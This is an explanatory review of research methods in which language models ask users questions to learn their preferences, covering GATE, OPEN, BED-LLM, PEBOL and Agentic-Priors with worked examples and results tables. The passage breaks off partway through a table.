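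The 2025 paper reports that open-ended questions significantly outperformed prompts on email, but neither open-ended nor yes-or-no questions were significantly better than no elicitation. If prompts lower p(correct) by 0.02 and open-ended questions raise it by 0.02, the 0.04 difference between them could be statistically significant even though the 0.02 gain over no elicitation is not. Someone choosing between prompts and questions would still pick the questions, but the result doesn't show that asking them was worth the user's five minutes.

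In the email task, only generative active learning, in which the model invents examples, was significantly better than no elicitation. This makes sense because few people could write down the rules for email addresses, but most can immediately judge a particular one. One participant rejected an address containing a plus sign and the word "alias", then accepted one with an underscore and a hyphen. These answers reveal a distinction that the participant might never have described.

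The test set may also have favoured this method, which prompts GPT-4 to invent edge cases as examples, because the researchers had filled the test with them too. GPT-4 presumably needs little help with the ordinary addresses found in most real email, so the differences between methods would probably be smaller there.

The email groups were also the smallest, with 19 or 20 people for each type of GATE query. Some participants came from computer science programmes and probably knew more about the rules than the rest, which would add to the variation within groups.

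### How much of the advantage is speed

When Li and colleagues compared only the scores after five minutes, GATE still generally did better than the baselines, but fewer of the differences were significant. They conclude that GATE reaches a good level sooner and then stops improving much, so further questions may not be worth asking.

An early gain matters most for a reader who would leave after two minutes. A reader willing to spend the full five minutes has less to gain from GATE, and might do nearly as well with a carefully written paragraph. The levelling off also suggests that a system could stop sooner and save the user some effort.

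The researchers also scored the predictions with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a case the person accepted than to one they rejected. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The general pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and the results varied more. This made it harder to establish significant differences.

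Li and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, which means that GPT-4's probabilities don't match how often its predictions turn out to be true. A probability of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for one article as for another, which makes the ranking less accurate. Another reason could be that p(correct) rewards confident predictions. If a participant writes that they read almost everything, GPT-4 can raise all 16 of its probabilities. That improves p(correct) for someone who says yes to most articles, but leaves the order of the articles unchanged. The order matters a lot for a news site because only a few articles fit at the top of the page.

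### What the participants reported

After the five minutes, participants rated the session's mental demand from 1 to 7, using a question adapted from a NASA workload questionnaire. They generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so. They found labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions easiest.

The abstracts of both versions report that interactive elicitation takes less effort than prompting or labelling examples. The results section supports this for prompting, but less clearly for labelling, which it lists among the least demanding activities. Open-ended questions gave the best predictions for articles, but they were not among the easiest to answer. A designer who wanted to keep users from giving up might reasonably choose yes-or-no questions and accept somewhat worse predictions.

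Li and colleagues also tested whether the questions changed people's opinions. If a chatbot nudges people towards more predictable opinions, its predictions will look better even if it hasn't learned what they originally wanted. For each test case, the researchers compared the share of people who said yes after using GATE with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. The shares were generally close, and the researchers found no sign of a shift.

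This rules out a large effect in one direction, such as the questions making everyone more tolerant of stealing, but not changes that cancel out, such as five people becoming more tolerant and five less so. The researchers also didn't ask anyone the same question before and after the session, and writing a prompt for five minutes may itself change what a person thinks.

Participants could also look back at their own answers while they judged the test cases. The researchers told them to ignore those answers if their intuition about a case differed, but could not check whether they did. Anyone who tried to be consistent would have been easier to predict than in ordinary life. The study also can't show whether participants would have read the articles, because it recorded only what they said they would like to read.

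### A change of emphasis between 2023 and 2025

Li and colleagues posted the preprint on 17 October 2023. They highlight yes-or-no questions, which scored higher than prompts in every task. They also report that GATE methods improved on prompts in seven of ten settings by the area under the curve, and in six of ten by the final score. It isn't clear where the tenth setting comes from, since three types of query in three tasks make nine.

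The abstract of the version published in 2025 presents open-ended questions as the way to carry out GATE. Its main claim is that they match prompts on the moral task and beat the older methods on the other two. Group sizes are the same in both papers. The two accounts are compatible, since yes-or-no questions can do better than prompts on all three tasks while open-ended questions have the clearest advantage on articles.

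But the change shows that the evidence for a best type of question is weak. When three types are compared, the highest-scoring type usually owes part of its lead to luck. Testing a new group of participants would better show whether open-ended questions work best. The evidence is stronger that some kind of generated question beat the alternatives on articles, because that finding doesn't depend on picking the best type.

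The purpose of the email task changed too. The preprint presents it as a way to collect software requirements, with a developer deciding which addresses a program should accept. The 2025 paper presents it as a way to find out what someone already believes about a subject, for instance before teaching them. The later description fits the instructions better, since participants had to give their intuitions about what looks like an address. But GPT-4's prompt mentioned building a format checker, and GPT-4 asked one participant whether they wanted to enforce a length limit. The participant replied that "we" needed a limit of 128 characters, which sounds more like a design decision than an intuition.

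### Other models, and other people

The 2025 paper adds two checks with other models. In the article task, the researchers tested six combinations, pairing questions from GPT-4, questions from Mixtral or user-written prompts with predictions from either model. Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4 in both roles, even though its questions tended to stay on one topic. The paper's description of this check mentions open-ended questions in one place but lists yes-or-no questions among the conditions, so it is unclear whether the check included the question type that did best with GPT-4.

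In the other check, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, made predictions from the transcripts GPT-4 had collected. Open-ended questions still beat every baseline on articles, but the email results were weaker. Li and colleagues traced this to answers that participants had probably given by mistake. One person said no when GPT-4 asked whether an address needs a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted user@domain.edu in the test. GPT-4o relied on the earlier answer and predicted a no, while GPT-4 correctly predicted a yes.

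Unlike the older Bayesian methods, GATE has no set allowance for wrong answers. The weight it gives a doubtful answer depends on the language model and can change when the model does. A newer model is therefore not necessarily better at predicting a person who makes mistakes.

Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment in its original form through OpenAI's standard service, because Li and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI scheduled that version for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's developer forum. OpenAI also plans to withdraw the remaining standard versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model instead. Researchers can still give the saved transcripts to a new predictor, as was done with GPT-4o, but they need new participants to test a new questioner.

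Stronger models could change the comparison in either direction. They might learn more in five minutes by asking better questions, but they might also infer more from a short prompt, leaving less for the questions to add. Li and colleagues suggested studying how the results change with larger models.

New participants should also come from more places. Everyone in the experiment spoke English and lived in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out much of the range of human preferences. The same questions may also be less useful for people from other countries. When a reader mentions a hobby, GPT-4 uses what it learned from its training text to guess what else that person might like. If that text contains less about people from other countries, its guesses about them may be worse.

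## 2023 to 2025: calculating which question would tell most

In December 2023, two months after Li and colleagues posted their preprint, *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis) criticised prompted models for asking questions that are relevant but not informative. In the paper's example, GPT-4 has to find out which of six phone cases a customer wants. Five of the six are plastic, and five are for iPhones. GPT-4 asks whether the case is plastic, then whether it is for an iPhone, and then goes through the colours one by one. It takes five questions to reach the purple case, as many as it would take to name the products in turn, although three well-chosen questions are always enough to identify the right case.

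Expected information gain explains the difference. If all six cases are equally likely, asking about plastic gains only 0.65 bits, because the answer will probably rule out just one case. Two of the cases are red, so asking about red gains 0.92 bits.

GPT-4 was better at other parts of the job. It could write a varied list of questions, and it could tell how a customer who wanted a particular product would answer each one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues kept the model for those parts and chose the question by calculation:

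1. The program starts by treating every product on the list as equally likely to be the one the customer wants.
2. GPT-4 writes a list of yes-or-no questions, and the program compares eight of them.
3. For each question and each product, GPT-4 answers as a customer who wants that product would.
4. The program uses these predicted answers to score the questions, and asks the customer the best one.
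5. It then drops every product whose predicted answer differs from the customer's real answer, and returns to step 2.

The paper gives two ways to score a question. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty that would remain after the answer, so the best question has the lowest score. Expected model change is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance, between the probabilities before and after the answer, so the best question has the highest score. The researchers prove that both rules choose the same question in their setting. The rules also agree in general, because the average divergence equals the expected reduction in entropy, known as the expected information gain. Since every predicted answer here is a definite yes or no, both rules favour the question that divides the remaining products most evenly.

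The test consisted of 150 shopping tasks, each with ten real products of one type. GPT-4 also simulated the customer, with the wanted product in its prompt. The researchers compared their method with plain prompting and with ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. From the second question on, their method did better than both, and it did better with three questions than either alternative did with four. Three yes-or-no answers can divide ten products into at most eight groups, so even with perfect questions, a model would pick the right product only 80 per cent of the time on average. The method also did better when a similar product earned partial credit.

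However, the simulated customer was unusually easy to predict, because the program predicted its answers with the same model and prompt that produced them. Real shoppers make mistakes, and a single wrong answer would permanently remove the product they want. The task also assumed the customer wants exactly one of the ten products, which suits shopping for a phone case better than choosing what to read.

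### OPEN: ten topics and a set of weights

In March 2024, Handa and colleagues, including all four GATE authors, published OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), a method that allows for degrees of preference and unreliable answers. It uses the older Bayesian mathematics but gets its list of features from GPT-4.

For news, OPEN prompts GPT-4 to list ten topics that may affect which articles people choose, in order of likely interest. The prompt specifies a broad list that leaves out topics on which the user's preference would be obvious. GPT-4's topics included politics and current affairs, sports and recreation, food and cooking, and science and environment.

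The user's preferences, θ, are ten weights, one for each topic. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, so the program starts by treating liking and disliking a topic as equally likely. GPT-4's ranking affects only the width of the curve. The program multiplies a common width by 1.2 − 0.12i, where i is the topic's position in the ranking. If i starts at zero, the factor is 1.2 for the top topic and 0.12 for the last.

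The prior therefore allows for strong feelings about the top topic and hardly any about the last. Early questions will tend to concern topics near the top, where uncertainty is greater. This saves time if GPT-4's ranking suits the user, but the system will take longer to recognise a user with a passion for the tenth topic.

Each question offers a choice between two articles, each of which covers two topics. Ten topics give 45 combinations of two, which form 990 pairs. OPEN calculates the expected information gain of every pair and picks the pair with the highest. In 360 of the pairs, the two articles share a topic, which adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

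GPT-4 puts the selected pair into words and invents an example article for each option. The user then picks A or B. After preliminary tests, Handa and colleagues settled on ten topics, with two per article, to balance how informative the questions are against the mental effort of answering them.

### One answer, step by step

Computing the exact posterior for ten weights is impractical, so OPEN approximates it with a particle filter. This method represents the probabilities with a sample of possible users, which Handa and colleagues call personas. Each persona is a set of ten weights drawn at random from the prior.

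Suppose there are only four personas, and the question offers an article on sport and cooking (A) or one on science and cooking (B). Both articles cover cooking, so only the weights for sport and science affect the choice. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that each persona would choose A. For a persona with weights of 1 for sport and −1 for science, the scores differ by 2, so the chance is σ(2), or about 0.88.

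| Weight for sport | Weight for science | Share before | Chance of choosing A | Share after the user chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

When the user chooses A, the program multiplies each persona's share by the chance in the fourth column, then divides by the total so that the shares add up to one. The average weight for sport rises from 0 to 0.38, and the average for science falls from 0 to −0.38. Uncertainty about which persona fits the user drops from 2 bits to 1.76. The gain is small because two personas have no preference between these articles and the other two might pick either.

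If the program only reweighted the same personas, a few of them would soon hold nearly all the probability. OPEN therefore replaces all the personas after each answer. It fits a bell curve to them, counting each in proportion to its new share of the probability, and draws new personas from that curve. In the example, the new weights for sport would cluster around 0.38. (The formula for the average in the paper's appendix leaves out the personas' shares, which looks like a misprint.) A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate possibilities, such as a reader either loving finance or hating it.

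To predict which of two real articles a user would choose, the program has GPT-4 rate each article on the ten topics. It then calculates the chance that each persona would prefer each article, averages these chances across the personas and predicts the article with the higher average.

### What people's choices showed

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on English speakers in the United States, whom they recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions for up to five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times, based on the headline and opening lines. The articles ranged from a cooking column to a report on the fight to govern Myanmar. The researchers combined different sources of questions with different predictors:

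| Questions | Predictor | People |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN's pairs, put into words | OPEN | 44 |
| OPEN's pairs, put into words | GPT-4 | 44 |
| OPEN's pairs, shown as lists of numbers | OPEN | 39 |
| GPT-4's own pairs | OPEN | 48 |
| GPT-4's own pairs | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4's open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 39 |

The measure, called time-integrated delta accuracy, is similar to the area under the curve in the GATE experiment. After each answer, the researchers calculated the share of the 15 choices that the predictor got right and subtracted the share it got right before any answers. They then added up these improvements over the session. Because the measure counts only right and wrong choices, a predictor can't raise its score by being overconfident, as it could with p(correct).

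The best score came from using OPEN for both the questions and the predictions. The score was lower when GPT-4 made the predictions from OPEN's questions, so the Bayesian model made better use of the answers. OPEN's pairs also scored higher than GPT-4's when OPEN made the predictions, which suggests that calculating the question helped. People gave much less useful answers when they had to work out what lists of numbers meant than when the question was put into words, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

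But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions did far better than pairs, including the pairs that OPEN had calculated. This fits the GATE result for articles. OPEN's predictor can't use open-ended answers, because its update accepts only a choice between two options. Handa and colleagues didn't combine open-ended questions with a Bayesian predictor, but they suggest trying it.

The measure may also favour OPEN's predictor. OPEN's prior is centred on zero, so its predictions before any answers are little better than chance. GPT-4 can use general knowledge to guess which of two articles more people would like. If those guesses are better than chance, GPT-4 starts higher and has less room to improve, even if both predictors finish at the same level. The groups also had only about 40 people each, so the study could easily have missed modest differences.

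### Rankings, weights and repeated questions

The researchers also asked participants to rank the ten topics by importance. They converted each ranking into weights in two ways, with values falling either evenly or exponentially down the list, and used the weights to predict the same choices. These predictions were less accurate than those from the weights OPEN had learned. Predictions based only on OPEN's own ranking of the topics, without its weights, were also less accurate.

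Part of the reason is that a ranking doesn't show how much more a reader likes one topic than another. Suppose a reader ranks science first, food second and travel third. If the weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.4, an article about science beats one about food and travel by 2 to 0.9. If the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the ranking is the same but the science article loses by 1 to 1.7. A ranking also doesn't show which topics the reader dislikes.

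Handa and colleagues conclude that methods based only on what users write, such as prompts, may be less useful than methods that track weights. Their result is weaker evidence against prompts than against rankings, because a user can write "I'll read almost anything about science, and food only if there's a recipe", which conveys much more than an order of topics. The study had no group that wrote prompts, so it doesn't show whether OPEN would work better than prompts.

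Some participants who got GPT-4's open-ended questions found them repetitive. One complained that the chatbot asked the same question in the same way and should have gone deeper. Another said it ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The transcripts supported both complaints. GPT-4 repeated itself even though its prompt, much like GATE's, included an instruction to ask about different aspects each time. Participants rated every method about equally mentally demanding, so OPEN made better predictions without asking harder questions.

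Unlike GATE, OPEN lets a designer look up how much weight the system gives to science and how uncertain it is about that weight. But OPEN still has the main limitation of a fixed list. It can't distinguish the tennis player who wants a better serve from the fan who follows tournaments, because both like "sports and recreation".

The invented examples could add to the problem. If the example for sport is about a Wimbledon final, the tennis player may reject it because of that detail, and the update would lower the weight for sport as a whole. Handa and colleagues suggest that a later version could add new features during the conversation.

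### BED-LLM: preferences written as text

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, August 2025), short for Bayesian experimental design with large language models, removed the fixed list. In this method, θ can be anything a language model can write down. For film recommendations, it is a paragraph about the user's tastes. Such a paragraph could describe someone who plays tennis but finds professional matches dull, a distinction that OPEN's ten topics can't express.

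Nobody can list every paragraph that might describe a user, so the method works with a small sample. At each turn, the language model reads the questions and answers so far and writes a varied batch of hypotheses about the user. For each hypothesis, the program prompts the model to estimate how likely a user who fits it would be to give each past answer, and rejects the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. It also keeps surviving hypotheses from earlier turns, removes duplicates and treats the remaining hypotheses as equally likely.

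The check is necessary because language models don't reliably use what they have been told. In a guessing game about famous people, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male. The models also tend to narrow their guesses too early. When the researchers repeatedly asked a model for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, most of its suggestions were the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh.

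The model then writes candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, and the program estimates the expected information gain of each one. It uses a rearranged version of the formula:

EIG(q) = H[y | q] − E_θ H[y | q, θ]

H[y | q] is the uncertainty about the answer when the user's preferences are unknown, and the last term is the average uncertainty that would remain if they were known. This formula gives the same result as the earlier one, but the program only has to measure uncertainty over a few possible answers instead of whole paragraphs. Where possible, it reads each answer's probability directly from the language model's output.

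Suppose a user is equally likely to fit either of two profiles, a horror fan or a fan of romantic films. "Would you rather watch horror or romance?" might get the answer the profile predicts nine times out of ten. Both answers are equally likely overall, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing the profile would reduce it to 0.47 bits, so the question's information gain is 0.53 bits. "Do you prefer chocolate or vanilla ice cream?" may also divide people evenly, but knowing someone's taste in films doesn't help predict the answer. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

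The method of Piriyakulkij and colleagues cannot make this distinction. It predicts a definite answer for every hypothesis, which sets the last term to zero. If the model happened to predict chocolate for the horror fan and vanilla for the other, the question about ice cream would appear to provide a full bit of information.

### Guessing games and films

Choudhury and colleagues first tested the method on 20 Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify something with up to 20 questions. They used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, with a language model giving the answers. These are the percentages that GPT-4o identified:

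| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Own judgement of which candidate is most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM without the check against past answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own judgement is the most relevant to GATE, which relies on instructing the model to ask the most informative question. GPT-4o had the same kind of candidate questions as BED-LLM and only had to pick the best one. It did better than with plain prompting, but worse than BED-LLM's calculation on all three sets.

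Learning someone's taste is harder to define than identifying an animal, so the researchers also ran a test on film preferences. OpenAI's o3 model turned the ratings of each of 200 real MovieLens users into a paragraph about that person's tastes. A language model then answered five multiple-choice questions as that person. Each question had four specific answers and a "none of the above". After every answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the simulated user scored them from 1 to 5.

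BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. The advantage was less striking than in 20 Questions because prompting worked better on this task. A version without the formula's last term, which chose questions only by how uncertain their answers were, did no better than prompting. For films, the gain came from also avoiding questions whose answers reveal little about taste.

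The ratings in this test came from real people, but a simulated user answered the questions. One model wrote the profiles, and another decided whether a recommended film matched them. A profile is also tidier than a person's tastes, and the simulated user can consult it before every answer.

In the film test, the program's minimum target was also only five hypotheses at a time. Choudhury and colleagues tested how many hypotheses were needed at one point in a game of 20 Questions, and found that the ranking of five candidate questions was stable once there were ten hypotheses. Tastes in films vary in more ways than the identity of a celebrity, so five one-paragraph hypotheses may miss the difference that matters.

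### What each method gives up

| | Piriyakulkij and colleagues | OPEN | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system tries to learn | One product from a list | Weights for ten topics | A description in words |
| Questions it compares | 8 | All 990 pairs | 8 for films, 15 for 20 Questions |
| Source of the answer probabilities | The language model, yes or no only | The Bradley–Terry formula | The language model |
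| After an unlikely answer | Removes the product | Lowers the persona's share | Removes the hypothesis if the probability is below 0.2 |

Because OPEN uses fixed features, it can score every question it is able to ask and use Bayes' rule to determine how much each answer counts. The result is still an approximation because the personas are a random sample, but a larger sample would make it more accurate. BED-LLM is more flexible but gives up most of these advantages. It picks the best of the questions the model happens to write, based on the hypotheses the model happens to generate.

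BED-LLM also handles answers more crudely. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under another, Bayes' rule would make the first hypothesis 3.6 times as likely as the second. BED-LLM keeps both and treats them as equally likely. When a question has five options, a profile that says nothing on the subject might give each option a probability of about 0.2. BED-LLM could then reject the profile because of a small variation in the model's estimate, even though the answer doesn't contradict the profile.

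Choudhury and colleagues consider OPEN's approach a good choice when the problem is well defined and a suitable Bayesian model already exists. They did not include it in the film test, so there is no direct comparison with their own method.

BED-LLM is slower than plain prompting. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took two hours and 29 minutes, compared with 26 minutes. On a news site, the reader would wait longer for each question but might need to answer fewer if the questions were better.

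None of the three calculations accounts for the chance that a user will skip a question because it takes too much effort. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the expected information gain for the chance that people respond, much as Rashid and colleagues did for films in 2002. The 2026 method estimates a group's preferences, but the same adjustment would make sense for one user.

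### The cost of looking one question ahead

All three methods choose the question that looks best now, without considering what it would make possible later. Suppose a bookshop's program can ask two questions before recommending either a mystery or an adventure story. The customer may be buying for themselves or for a friend, and the customer and the friend are each equally likely to prefer either kind. The available questions are who the book is for, whether the customer prefers mysteries, and whether the friend does.

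The best plan is to ask who the book is for and then ask about that person's taste, which settles the matter. But the answer to "Who is it for?" says nothing by itself about which kind of book to recommend. Whether a one-step calculation picks it depends on what the program is trying to learn:

| Expected gain in bits about | "Who is it for?" | "Do you prefer mysteries?" |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of book to recommend | 0 | 0.19 |
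| The recipient and both people's tastes | 1 | 1 |
| The recipient and that person's taste | 1 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the program first asks about the customer's own taste. Whatever it asks next, half the uncertainty about the recommendation will remain on average. In the middle row, all the questions tie, so the program may waste one asking about the wrong person's taste. The program reliably asks who the book is for only in the bottom row.

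Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, studied this problem with artificial classification tasks in which one answer shows where to look for the others. When the system tried to learn every feature of a case, a one-step score ranked the questions about equally and did badly. When it tried to learn only the parts that mattered for the decision, choosing questions by the one-step score and calculating when to stop worked as well as planning the whole sequence, and took between a fifth and a nineteenth of the computation. For preferences, this suggests that a well-chosen θ can partly make up for not planning ahead, though someone has to know in advance which parts of a person's taste will matter.

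Full planning soon requires too much computation. OPEN has 990 questions with two possible answers each, so choosing one question means considering 1,980 outcomes. Looking two questions ahead involves about 3.9 million combinations, and three questions ahead nearly 7.8 billion. Choudhury and colleagues agree that the best goal would be the lowest uncertainty at the end of the conversation, but say that computing this is usually infeasible.

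Considering fewer questions takes less computation. In *CA-BED*, Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose three questions at each step and chose between them by looking two steps ahead. In a version of 20 Questions with 111 possible targets, this raised the success rate from 58 per cent with plain prompting to 83 per cent. The experiment did not include a version of the same system that looked only one step ahead, so it doesn't show how much the extra step contributed.

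A related comparison suggests that how a method treated doubtful answers mattered a great deal. Arnould and colleagues also ran an older planning method that looks equally far ahead but eliminates every target that doesn't match an answer. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time. When they changed it to lower the probability of those targets instead, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, although the average game grew from about seven questions to 13. A language model simulated the answers here too, and even those were inconsistent enough for strict elimination to lower the success rate.

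Planning can also happen before the conversation starts. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a model by rewarding it for the information its questions were expected to yield, including information from later questions. The trained model then writes its next question without running the calculation during the conversation.

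## 2024 to 2026: questions for recommending items to a new user

OPEN learns weights for a user's tastes, and BED-LLM writes a description of them before it recommends films. A shop or streaming service has a narrower goal, which is to include something the user will like among perhaps ten suggestions. It doesn't need to know how strongly the user dislikes the thousands of other items, so a question that only distinguishes between disliked items wastes the user's time, however informative it is.

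Suppose a news site can recommend one article to a new reader, and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the reader would enjoy a piece on tennis drills. The reader is equally likely to be a keen cook, with a 90 per cent chance of enjoying a recipe, or not, with a 10 per cent chance. The reader's chance of enjoying a tax guide is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero. A reliable answer about cooking or tax would provide one bit of information, but only the cooking answer would improve the recommendation. The site could then give keen cooks the recipe and everyone else the drills, which would raise the average chance of success from 60 to 75 per cent. The tax answer would leave it at 60 per cent, because the tax guide is never the best choice.

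Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function with as few measurements as possible. Here the function is how much the user would like each item, and the measurements are the user's answers. The system has to balance exploitation, which means asking about items that already look promising, against exploration, which means asking about items whose appeal is uncertain. If it exploits too much, it keeps asking about a taste the user has already revealed, and if it explores too much, it asks about things the user is unlikely to want.

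### PEBOL: a belief about every item

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system that uses this approach. PEBOL needs a written description of each item, such as a film's title, genres and tags, but no ratings from other users and no list of features.

PEBOL treats an item's appeal as an unknown number from 0 (complete dislike) to 1 (complete liking). It represents its uncertainty about that number with a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters. The parameter α counts the evidence that the user would like the item, and β the evidence against. Both start at 1, which makes every level of appeal equally likely. The item's expected appeal is α / (α + β).

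Each round has five steps:

1. A rule picks one item, based on the current beliefs.
2. A language model reads that item's description and names an aspect of it in up to three words, avoiding aspects it has already used.
3. The model turns the aspect into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user is interested in films with patriotic themes.
4. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, compares the answer with every item's description. For each item, it gives the probability w that the description implies the preference the user has just expressed.
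5. The program adds w to the item's α and 1 − w to its β.

At any point, the program can recommend the ten items with the highest expected appeal. The user never has to judge the item picked in step 1, which may be a film they have never heard of.

Austin and colleagues tried several rules for picking the item. Thompson sampling draws a random value from each item's curve and picks the item with the highest draw. When the system knows little, the curves are wide, so almost any item can be picked. As evidence accumulates, the curves narrow and the likely favourites are picked more often. The upper confidence bound rule takes a high percentile of each curve, such as the 90th, as an optimistic estimate of the item's appeal, and picks the item with the highest estimate. An item can score well on this rule because it looks good or because the system is still unsure about it.

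### One round with three articles

Suppose a site has three articles, and its new reader is the tennis player who wants a better serve but finds professional matches dull. Each article starts with an expected appeal of 0.5. Thompson sampling happens to draw 0.42 for an article on serving drills, 0.71 for a report on the Wimbledon final and 0.30 for a guide to pensions, so it picks the Wimbledon report. The language model names the aspect "tennis" and asks whether the reader likes articles about it. The reader says yes.

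| Article | Probability w | New α | New β | Expected appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving drills | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Wimbledon final | 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Pensions | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.35 |

After one answer, the program has updated all three beliefs, but the wrong tennis article is slightly ahead. Suppose the program next asks about professional matches, and the reader says no. The program then compares each description with "not professional matches". If w is 0.80 for the drills, 0.05 for Wimbledon and 0.90 for pensions, their expected appeal becomes 0.68, 0.50 and 0.49, respectively.

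The drills now clearly rank first. But the pensions guide has risen from 0.35 to 0.49 only because it isn't about professional matches. In PEBOL, when a user answers no to a question about an aspect, that answer counts in favour of every item that lacks the aspect, including items the user has no interest in.

### Scores with simulated users

Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on 100 films from MovieLens, 100 Philadelphia restaurants from the review site Yelp, and 100 recipes from a research collection called Recipe-MPR. For each test, they simulated 100 users by giving GPT-3.5 the description of one item per user and having it answer yes or no as a person who liked that item.

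After ten questions, the system recommended ten items. It scored 1 if the user's item came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if the item was missing. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. A random list would score about 0.03. The experiment compared PEBOL with GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. Each of these two models received all 100 descriptions and the conversation so far, and used them to ask the questions and make the recommendations.

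| Mean reciprocal rank after ten questions | Best version of PEBOL | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Films | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Recipes | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is fairer, because PEBOL also used GPT-3.5 to write its questions. PEBOL's lead of 0.01 over Gemini Pro on recipes is too small to mean much, especially since the table shows the best of several versions of PEBOL.

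Even the best score is low for ten questions. Seven perfect yes-or-no answers could identify one item from a hundred, but PEBOL asks about broad aspects and treats the answers as uncertain evidence. Treating them as uncertain helps when users make mistakes. When the researchers replaced up to half the answers with a random yes or no, at least one version of PEBOL still beat both alternatives on every set of items.

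Much of PEBOL's advantage came from avoiding repeated questions. In one published conversation, GPT-3.5 asked the same question twice in a row. PEBOL keeps a list of the aspects it has already used. Removing that list lowered its score with Thompson sampling on restaurants from 0.27 to 0.16, slightly below Gemini Pro's.

The rule for picking items seems to have mattered less. The scores for the different rules overlapped a lot, and even random picks led to better recommendations over time for films and restaurants. The upper confidence bound also performed much like a greedy rule that always picks the item with the highest expected appeal. This is because w and 1 − w sum to one, so every answer adds the same total evidence to every item. The item with the highest average therefore also has the highest value at any percentile, and the two rules pick the same item unless there is a tie. The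 experiment is better evidence for keeping a belief about each item than for any particular way of balancing exploration and exploitation.

The simulated users were also simpler than real ones, who like many films and can't check a description before answering. Austin and colleagues say PEBOL still needs tests with people. PEBOL would also be slow on a large site because it runs the entailment model once per item after every answer, which would mean 160,000 runs per answer for the article collection in the GATE experiment.

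### Agentic-Priors: a guess before the first choice

PEBOL starts with the same belief about every item. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, instead use a language model to guess a new user's preferences before the user has chosen anything. The model receives a description of the choice and, optionally, some facts about the user. It predicts the trade-offs the user would probably make, and the program turns these into the prior of a choice model. The user's choices then update that prior by Bayes' rule.

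The choice model is the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options:

p(j) = exp(θ·x_j) / Σ_l exp(θ·x_l)

Here x_j lists the attributes of option j, such as its price and travel time, and θ contains the user's weights for them. The sum in the denominator covers all the options.

A language model has little basis for guessing the weights directly, because they have no natural units. It can more easily estimate how much someone would pay to save an hour of travel. Suppose it estimates 30 francs for a Swiss traveller. A train costs 80 francs and takes two and a half hours, while a proposed high-speed maglev line costs 100 francs and takes one hour. At that rate, the train costs the equivalent of 155 francs and the maglev 130, a difference of 25 francs.

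The program treats a price difference of one standard deviation as one point in the score. If that is 50 francs, the maglev is half a point ahead, and the formula gives it a 62 per cent chance against the train. (The language model also estimates how much extra the traveller would pay for one type of transport over another at equal time and cost, which this example leaves out.)

Arcanjo and colleagues use these weights as the centre of the prior and put a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each, wide enough for real choices to shift the estimate. If the traveller keeps picking the slow, cheap train, the estimated value of their time falls. OPEN's bell curves, by contrast, were all centred on zero.

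### Seven sets of choices

The researchers tested the method on records of real people's choices, with 100 test users from each of seven datasets. The London data came from actual trips, and the other six datasets came from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options. The amounts in the public credit card data were disguised, so the language model rated each feature from −100 to 100 instead of giving a price. The main tests used Qwen3-32B, an open model.

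| Correct predictions before any choice (%) | No information | AutoElicit | In-context learning, with profile | Agentic-Priors, no profile | Agentic-Priors, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
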